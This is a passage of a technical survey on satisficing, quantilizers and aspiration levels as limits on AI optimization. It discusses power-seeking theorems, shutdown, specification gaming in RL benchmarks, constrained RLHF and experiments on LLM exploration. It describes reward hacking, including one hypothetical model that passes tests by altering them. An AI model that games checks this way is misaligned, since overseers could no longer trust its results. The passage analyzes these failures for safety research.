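A maximizer survives in the four of six assignments where a fruit is worth 10, so its average chance of survival is also 2/3. An agent that accepts only an outcome worth exactly 5 has the same average. This is because each rule's choice depends only on the utilities. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes swaps the agent's chances of choosing them, so each outcome is equally likely over all six assignments. If there were 999 ways to survive and one way to die, the average chance of survival would be 99.9%.

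Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the utility function, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that swapping outcomes can turn set A into n different parts of set B. They prove that, for any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour B over A as favour A over B. The theorem covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, including satisficers, agents with exact targets, and agents that minimize utility.

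Better learning algorithms may be easier to retarget. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and few rewards, a standard DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing its reward can't send it elsewhere. An agent that can explore three more rooms will stay in the first if the key there is worth more than a sword in another room, but will leave if someone swaps the two values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently capable agents will tend to seek power in the real world for the same reason. They acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build such an agent.

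In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that rearranging utilities reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. An agent acts on the goals it has, and designers don't choose those goals by rearranging utilities at random. Thorstad is discussing an earlier theorem by Turner and others about optimal policies, but expects many of the criticisms to apply to its extensions.

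He also questions whether counting states is a good way to predict behaviour. In what he calls the Dreamland Problem, the designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it. Either the designer has found an easy way to make agents accept something like shutdown, or the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If the game had 100 different death scenes and each counted as an outcome, the satisficer's average chance of survival would fall from 67% to 2%.

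Thorstad separates the claim that power would help many agents from the claim that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) supports the first claim by arguing that survival, resources and information all increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. Satisficing matters more for the second claim. An agent that needs ten apples can get them without controlling the food supply, whereas an agent that wants as many apples as possible would benefit from controlling every orchard. A satisficer that picks at random among successful plans might still seize the orchards, but this requires plans that do so to be common, and the theorem doesn't measure how common they are in practice.

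### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a more precise way to limit the damage. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it imitates the best tenth of human behaviour, as judged by the proxy.

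If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{harm}].$$

A 10% quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 1% quantilizer at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if the designer does not know which actions are harmful.

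The satisficers in the table are also quantilizers, with the full set of options as the base distribution. About 24% of options score at least 1, so the first satisficer can cause at most 4.1 times the harm of random choice (it causes about twice as much). Only 0.5% score at least 5, so the second can cause at most 200 times the harm. A quantilizer's designer chooses q directly, whereas a satisficer's designer chooses S and may not know how few ordinary actions reach it.

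The bound also applies to Armstrong's concern. Building a maximizer may be an excellent way to reach a target level, but a quantilizer builds one at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the base distribution is human behavior and people would build a maximizer in one case in a million, a 1% quantilizer would build one in at most one case in ten thousand.

All of this depends on the base distribution being safe. If one in a thousand of its actions is catastrophic, a 0.1% quantilizer might choose only catastrophic actions. Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Each step of a ten-step harmful plan can become ten times more likely, which makes the whole plan up to 10^10 times more likely. A base distribution may also look safe because most of its actions achieve nothing. If users rerun the quantilizer until it does something useful, the risk depends on how safe the useful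 actions are.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an agent's true performance into the explicit reward U and an implicit reward that the designer left out. If the implicit reward is never positive, and averages at least −k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected U minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee. But the guarantee fails if the implicit reward can be arbitrarily large in both directions. For instance, suppose the implicit reward is +1,000 for half the base actions and −1,000 for the other half. Imitating the base distribution is safe on average, because the implicit reward averages zero, but the top half of actions by explicit reward could all be ones with an implicit reward of −1,000.

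Carey also ran what seems to be the closest thing to a direct test, using recorded human play in three simple environments with flawed proxies:

| Environment | Human runs | What the reward maximizer did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, rewarded for being far to the right | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go to the finish |
| Hopper, rewarded for leaning forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
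| Video Pinball, rewarded for the game score | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to prevent |

The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximizer in all three environments, but only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper was substantially better than plain imitation of the human runs. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including Video Pinball, the only one where the theory gave them a guarantee. The trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones, and each result came from five random seeds. The experiments are therefore better evidence that strong maximization of a bad proxy is harmful than that quantilizers improve on imitation.

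Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that multiplies the baseline probability of each policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the policy's expected proxy reward. However little information the proxy contains, there is some proxy and some degree of optimization for which this agent does better than the baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right degree. Like the quantilizer bound, it applies to agents that stay close to a baseline, which a satisficer with a fixed level may not do.

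### Whether the target or the safety criteria do the work

SatisfIA's agents aim for a target expected total and also use separate safety criteria, so any gain in safety could come from either. The target alone gives some protection. By Markov's inequality, if totals can't be negative and the expected total is t, the probability of a total of at least x is at most t/x. An agent with a target of 5 can therefore get 1,000 or more at most 0.5% of the time. If the target is a click rate of 5%, the agent can show a fake virus warning with a click rate of 30% to at most a sixth of visitors, whereas a satisficer could show it to everyone.

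This protection requires a correct model and covers only harm that comes with extreme scores. To avoid a harmful ad with a click rate of exactly 5%, the agent needs a safety criterion that can identify it.

The target also makes the criteria easier to apply. For example, an agent might be able to do nothing, carry out a mild plan worth 5 with a danger score of 1, or carry out an extreme plan worth 1,000 with a danger score of 50. A maximizer could multiply each plan's danger score by a weight and subtract the result from the plan's value. It would choose the extreme plan with any weight below 20 and do nothing with any weight above 20, so no weight would make it choose the mild plan. SatisfIA's agent with a target of 5 gains nothing from the extra 995, so even a small preference for safety can lead it to the mild plan. A maximizer with a strict limit of 2 on the danger score would also choose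 the mild plan here, but it would look for the highest proxy score among all plans within the limit, including plans whose danger scores are too low.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't automatically apply to an agent that also considers disordering potential, because that criterion depends on more than expected utility. The criterion may even favor keeping fewer options open. In the Pac-Man example, going left means dying, which leads to a single outcome and has a potential of zero bits, while going right leaves two outcomes open and has a potential of one bit. An agent that preferred low potential would go left. This preference could make an AI system more willing to accept shutdown, but it would also count against any plan that keeps the system able to do useful work later.

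The criteria offer less protection against self-modification and maximizing helpers. A powerful helper would probably score high on disordering potential, but only if the agent's world model predicts what the helper could do. The agent might also underestimate the danger of a plan that looks ordinary, such as delegating a task to existing software. Dima and colleagues deliberately let the agent occasionally choose worse-scoring actions, so a criterion makes such plans less likely but does not rule them out.

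An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing a maximizer and an aspiration-based agent, each with and without the criteria, in environments with known loopholes. Dima and colleagues' tests included no known loopholes and no maximizer for comparison.

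## Using aspiration levels with large language models

A designer can apply an aspiration level to a large language model during training, while the model generates text, or in a separate program that chooses among models or prompts. A model that acts as an agent might also have its own level. Evidence about one case isn't enough to draw conclusions about the others. For instance, a program can stop asking a model for answers once it gets one that is good enough, even if the model would have kept trying to improve its answers.

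### Limits on reward during training

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so pushing the score too high can make responses worse, for example too wordy.

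Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for the point where this happens and used it as an aspiration level. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of the original, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and variety stood in for human judgement. When they trained the model to maximize either reward alone, this average rose at first and then fell. They call the reward at the peak the proxy point. When they used both rewards together, the best pair of levels differed from the peaks they had found separately.

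In their most successful method, each reward has to hit its level exactly, and the model otherwise stays as close as possible to the original:

$$\max_\pi\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(\pi)=S_i\ \text{ for each reward } i.$$

Here π₀ is the original model, v_i is the expected total of reward i, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new model π has moved from π₀. The training program learns a weight for each reward, raising it while the reward is below its level and lowering it while the reward is above. Suppose a reply earns 1 if it has the right intent and 0 otherwise. If the original model gets the intent right 20% of the time and the level is 50%, the smallest change that reaches the level multiplies the odds of a right reply by four, which requires a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39.

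This resembles SatisfIA's design, with closeness to the original model in place of the safety criteria. Another version only requires each reward to be at least its level, as a satisficer would. Both versions had higher evaluation scores than standard training on a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. The exact version did slightly better by the end, perhaps because the "at least" version overshot the level for intent. The exact version was also more stable than standard training when Moskovitz and colleagues trained both for three times as long.

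The levels had to be accurate. When they were 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When they were 10% too high, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Finding the right levels took ten training runs and repeated access to the evaluation score, which a designer with only a proxy would not have. A search method that adjusted the levels during a single run also did well, but the range of reasonable levels was small enough that its starting guesses may already have included a good one.

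Later work has kept the constraints and improved the training. Moskovitz and colleagues could guarantee convergence only for an average over training, under idealized conditions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the final model, for problems with one primary objective and minimum levels for the others. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limits a cost estimated from people's comparisons of responses. Finding the right level is still a problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the 2023 method to a learned reward model, and finds the proxy point by first training without limits and checking the results against a second, "gold" reward model.

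Subtracting a penalty from the reward does not by itself enforce a level. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its penalties from a constrained problem but keeps their weights fixed, and acknowledges that it therefore doesn't solve that problem. In the example above, a fixed weight of 1.39 would move a model from 40% to 73%, past the level of 50%.

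### Thresholds while the model writes

A designer can also steer a trained model's output without retraining it. Return-conditioned policies do this by taking a requested return as an input. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which instead maximizes one reward while keeping others above set thresholds.

The paper motivates this with a test of harmlessness scores, which ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so the paper treats −12 as good enough. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and SITAlign solves this problem at every token:

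$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[Q_1]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q_i]\ge S_i\ \text{ for } i\ge 2.$$

Q_i is the score that the finished response can expect from reward model i after a given next token, and β sets how closely the program follows the original model π₀. For each token, the program does the following:

1. It takes ten likely next tokens from the original model.
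2. It has a baseline model complete the response after each token, and scores the completions with every reward model.
3. It computes a weight λ_i for each threshold, using an approximation because an exact calculation would be too slow.
4. It multiplies each token's original probability by exp(Σλ_iQ_i/β), where the primary reward has a weight of 1, and draws the next token from the result.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first. One leads to a helpfulness score of 2 and a harmlessness score of −20, and the other to scores of 1 and −8. With β = 1 and no threshold, the program would pick the safer token 27% of the time. To reach an expected harmlessness score of −12, it must pick that token two-thirds of the time, which requires a weight of about 0.14 on the harmlessness score.

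The other third of the time, it picks the token that leads to −20, because the threshold applies only to the expected score. The program tries to meet the threshold again at the next token, but by then this may be impossible.

The paper proves two bounds on how far SITAlign falls short of the ideal solution. If the weights are exact, the gap is at most

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_0)-\beta h,$$

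where ρ* and ρ₀ are the ideal and original models' distributions over whole responses, α is a setting of the baseline model, and h measures how far SITAlign's choices depart from that baseline. Approximating the weights adds at most Λ(βL + S_max), where Λ is the largest size the weights can have, L depends on how smoothly the problem responds to them, and S_max is the highest threshold. Both bounds concern a combined score that adds each threshold's weighted surplus or shortfall to the primary objective. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the program meets every threshold. In the example, one extra point of helpfulness would make up for missing the harmlessness threshold by about seven points.

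The experiments used three datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Dataset | Reward to maximize | Reward with a threshold | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Zephyr-7B |
| Anthropic-HH | Helpfulness | Humour | MPT-7B-Chat |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Summary quality | Faithfulness | Minotaur-7B |

The thresholds corresponded to a 50% win-tie rate, meaning GPT-4 rated the response at least as good as the baseline's on that quality half the time. The main comparison was with MOD, a 2024 method that maximizes a weighted combination of rewards. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness beat MOD's by 22.3%. With a threshold on humour, the gain was about 10%.

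MOD had higher win-tie rates on the rewards with thresholds, so SITAlign's gain in helpfulness came partly from giving up some harmlessness. Different weights might have given MOD a similar trade-off. Raising SITAlign's threshold reduced helpfulness and slightly increased harmlessness, until harmlessness levelled off. The practical advantage of a threshold is that the designer can state a requirement and let the program find the weights.

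SITAlign still maximizes its primary reward, limited only by the thresholds and a penalty for diverging from the original model. If the helpfulness score rewards confident but false answers, a threshold on harmlessness may not prevent them. The paper leaves open whether this kind of satisficing reduces reward over-optimization. Moskovitz and colleagues addressed this more directly by limiting the rewards they were worried about.

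### Choosing among models, prompts or answers

A separate program can treat whole models or prompts as the arms of a bandit. Suppose three models solve 90%, 70% and 50% of a company's coding tasks, and the company needs a model that solves at least 60%. Sat-UCB would keep the program's satisficing regret below a constant if those rates never change, but this guarantee no longer applies once a provider updates a model without notice.

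The guarantee covers the program's choice of model but not how that model behaves. If a model passes the company's tests by altering them, the program will record successes and keep using that model.

A company will usually care about cost as well. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) treats model selection as choosing from a short list of candidates based on several objectives. It removes any candidate if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It also draws on methods that let the user set a reservation level and an aspiration level for each objective. The reservation level is normally the minimum the user would accept, and the aspiration level is what they hope for.

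An outer program can also decide how many answers to request from one model. *BEACON* (2025) applies the theory of optimal stopping to this problem. In the classic version, each new answer costs c, the scores come from a known distribution F, and the program keeps the best answer so far. It should stop when that answer scores at least r, which solves

$$c=\int_r^\infty (y-r)\,dF(y).$$

The right-hand side is the expected improvement from one more answer. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, then r = 1 − √(2c), so the program should stop once an answer scores at least 0.8 when c is 0.02, or at least 0.6 when c is 0.08. This program looks like a satisficer, but it maximizes the final score minus c for every answer generated.

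*DORA Explorer* (2026), which adds a schedule that shifts a language model from exploration to exploitation, notes that a language model making the choices itself may give an invalid answer or choose differently when asked again. Standard bandit algorithms select an arm directly and avoid these problems.

### Language models as parts of a learning algorithm

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses language models to carry out the steps of posterior sampling, the version of Thompson sampling for many-step tasks. One model writes a plausible guess about how the environment works, based on a summary of what the agent has learned and what is still uncertain. A second chooses the actions that would be best if that guess were correct, and a third updates the summary after each episode.

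Arumugam and Griffiths tested this on a bandit with one arm that succeeded 60% of the time and four that succeeded 40% of the time. The result depended on the first model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. At a temperature of 1.2, the agent had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling. At 1, it often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, and they expect its regret to grow linearly in longer runs. The usual guarantees for Thompson sampling don't carry over automatically, because a written guess is only an approximate draw from the agent's beliefs.

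Another test, RiverSwim, gives a reward of 0.005 for swimming downstream and 1 for reaching the upstream end against the current. With GPT-4o, the agent couldn't keep track of the details. With o1-mini, it did about as well as standard posterior sampling on a river with three positions, but it had planning problems again on a longer river. The agent also beat three other language-model agents at Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden five-letter word. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents the design as a template for other agents.

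These agents look for the best action, so they have no aspiration level. A designer could try to turn one into a satisficer by telling the second model to accept any action within D of the best. In Wordle, the agent already simplifies its task by tracking only which words are still possible, and not the reward for every letter in every situation. This resembles Arumugam and Van Roy's work on learning good-enough models.

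### What language models do when they choose for themselves

When a language model chooses without such an algorithm, it often stops exploring too early. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on bandits with up to 20 arms. They told the models to maximize total reward over 50 steps. With ten arms and written reasoning, the two larger models tried 65% of the arms on average, and the smallest tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. They mostly stopped trying new arms after ten steps.

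The smallest model tended to repeat whichever action was most common in its history, even if the reward was low. The largest mostly avoided this but still favoured the best arm it had tried. Although 87% of the models' written reasoning was correct, they chose the greedy action 64% of the time even after correct reasoning. Training them on the rewards from these tasks made them explore more, though still not enough.

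Three studies from 2026 found similar behaviour in other settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, agents had 50 rounds to learn which of two peers was better at a task. They usually committed to one peer within a few rounds, and in many runs to the worse one. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* used language models to search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The models did well when there were many low points but did worse than a standard optimization algorithm when the best one was isolated. *Semantic Bandits* reports that associations with the names of the options bias exploration, and that models with eight billion parameters explored too little.

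In a different kind of test, the model must keep a quantity near a target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini a quantity that drifted at random. The model could add to it but not subtract. It received a small reward for each unit it added and a large penalty when the quantity was more than ten units from its target. Both models mostly succeeded over 100 steps.

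With two independent quantities, the models often did well for a while and then let one grow far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps, but the second ended 227 units above its target. In another, it added 15, 20, 25 and then 30 units to one quantity in successive steps, and eventually more than 300 at a time. By step 99, that quantity was 10,984 units above its target. In that step, the model received a reward of 325 for the units it added and a penalty of 109,840.

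Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe this as drifting into maximization, but the model was clearly not maximizing its total reward. They suggest, among other explanations, that it may have been maximizing the amount it added or continuing a pattern of rising numbers, but they don't claim to know the cause. They don't report how often the failures occurred, and some runs had none. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but the results do show that a short test can miss the problem.

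A model can also state a target and then raise it. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play slot machines. Prompts that encouraged them to set their own goals nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, while prompts to maximize reward didn't raise risk-taking in the same way. In 25–37% of games with the goal prompts, models raised a target they had already stated. The rate was about zero without those prompts, but this comparison may be misleading because a model that never states a target can't raise one.

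### Testing for an aspiration level

Settling on one option isn't enough to show that a model has an aspiration level. The Gemma models settled early even though they had instructions to maximize and no assigned aspiration level. In RiverSwim, the Reflexion agent gave up on the upstream reward after failed attempts and settled for 0.005, but that doesn't show that it considered 0.005 good enough.

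Persistence can have the same effect, because a model that sticks with its first choice would do so regardless of its aspiration level. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs, even though better goals became available. GPT-5 also persisted more than people did.

A model can use a consistent threshold and still be maximizing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts, which they accepted fairly consistently when their estimated chance of success was above some threshold. But if success pays 1 and failure costs 1, a maximizer of expected profit also accepts whenever that chance is above 50%. *CaRT* (2025) trains models by rewarding them for eventual success at the task, so they can learn when to stop gathering information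 without an aspiration level.

Sometimes the stopping rule is in the agent software rather than the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains that this software commonly limits the number of turns, the budget or the number of retries. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching after they have the key information, because a temporary subgoal has displaced the overall task. Such an agent might have a suitable aspiration level but fail to check whether it has reached it, so failing to stop doesn't necessarily mean the level is too high.

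A better experiment would vary only the aspiration level. Suppose the model has pulled one arm 200 times, with 140 successes, and has two untried arms and 300 pulls left. Half the runs use an aspiration level of 0.6 and the other half use 0.8. The first arm's observed success rate of 0.7 is about three standard errors from either level, so the model has good evidence that the arm meets the lower level but not the higher one.

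| How the model chooses | Level of 0.6 | Level of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the level | Stays with the first arm | Tries the other arms |
| Favours the best arm so far, or its first choice | Stays with the first arm | Stays with the first arm |
| Maximizes reward over the remaining pulls | Tries the other arms | Tries the other arms |

The first row is what Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call policy satisficing. If a model stayed in 60% of runs at one level and 40% at the other, the difference would be nearly three standard errors with 100 runs per level. With 30 runs per level, it would be only about 1.6 and could easily be chance.

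The experimenter would have to rule out other explanations. A level of 0.8 might suggest to a maximizer that an arm that good exists, so the instructions should say that the experimenter picked the level at random. The arms should have neutral names in random order. Some runs should mention 0.6 or 0.8 as an irrelevant number, to check whether the number alone changes the model's behaviour. A third level of 0.95, which none of the arms reaches, would also be useful. A satisficer should keep exploring at that level, as in the simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, while a greedy model would still settle on one arm.

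Changing the cost of trying a new option while keeping the level fixed would help to identify a maximizer that stops because of that cost. In the example with uniform scores, this maximizer lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 when the cost rises from 0.02 to 0.08. A model that keeps to a level of 0.7 would stop at 0.7 in both cases, as long as it is still willing to search. The reward scheme also matters, because a maximizer whose reward is capped at the level would pass the main test.

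This experiment would show that a model can follow an aspiration level in its instructions. To find out whether a model has acquired a level from training, an experimenter could train copies of it on the same tasks with different levels, then test them on new tasks without mentioning any level. If the copies trained with higher levels searched longer and accepted only better options, the training level would be the likely cause. The test runs should last at least 100 steps, since GPT-4o mini kept two quantities near their targets for about 40 steps before one of them diverged.
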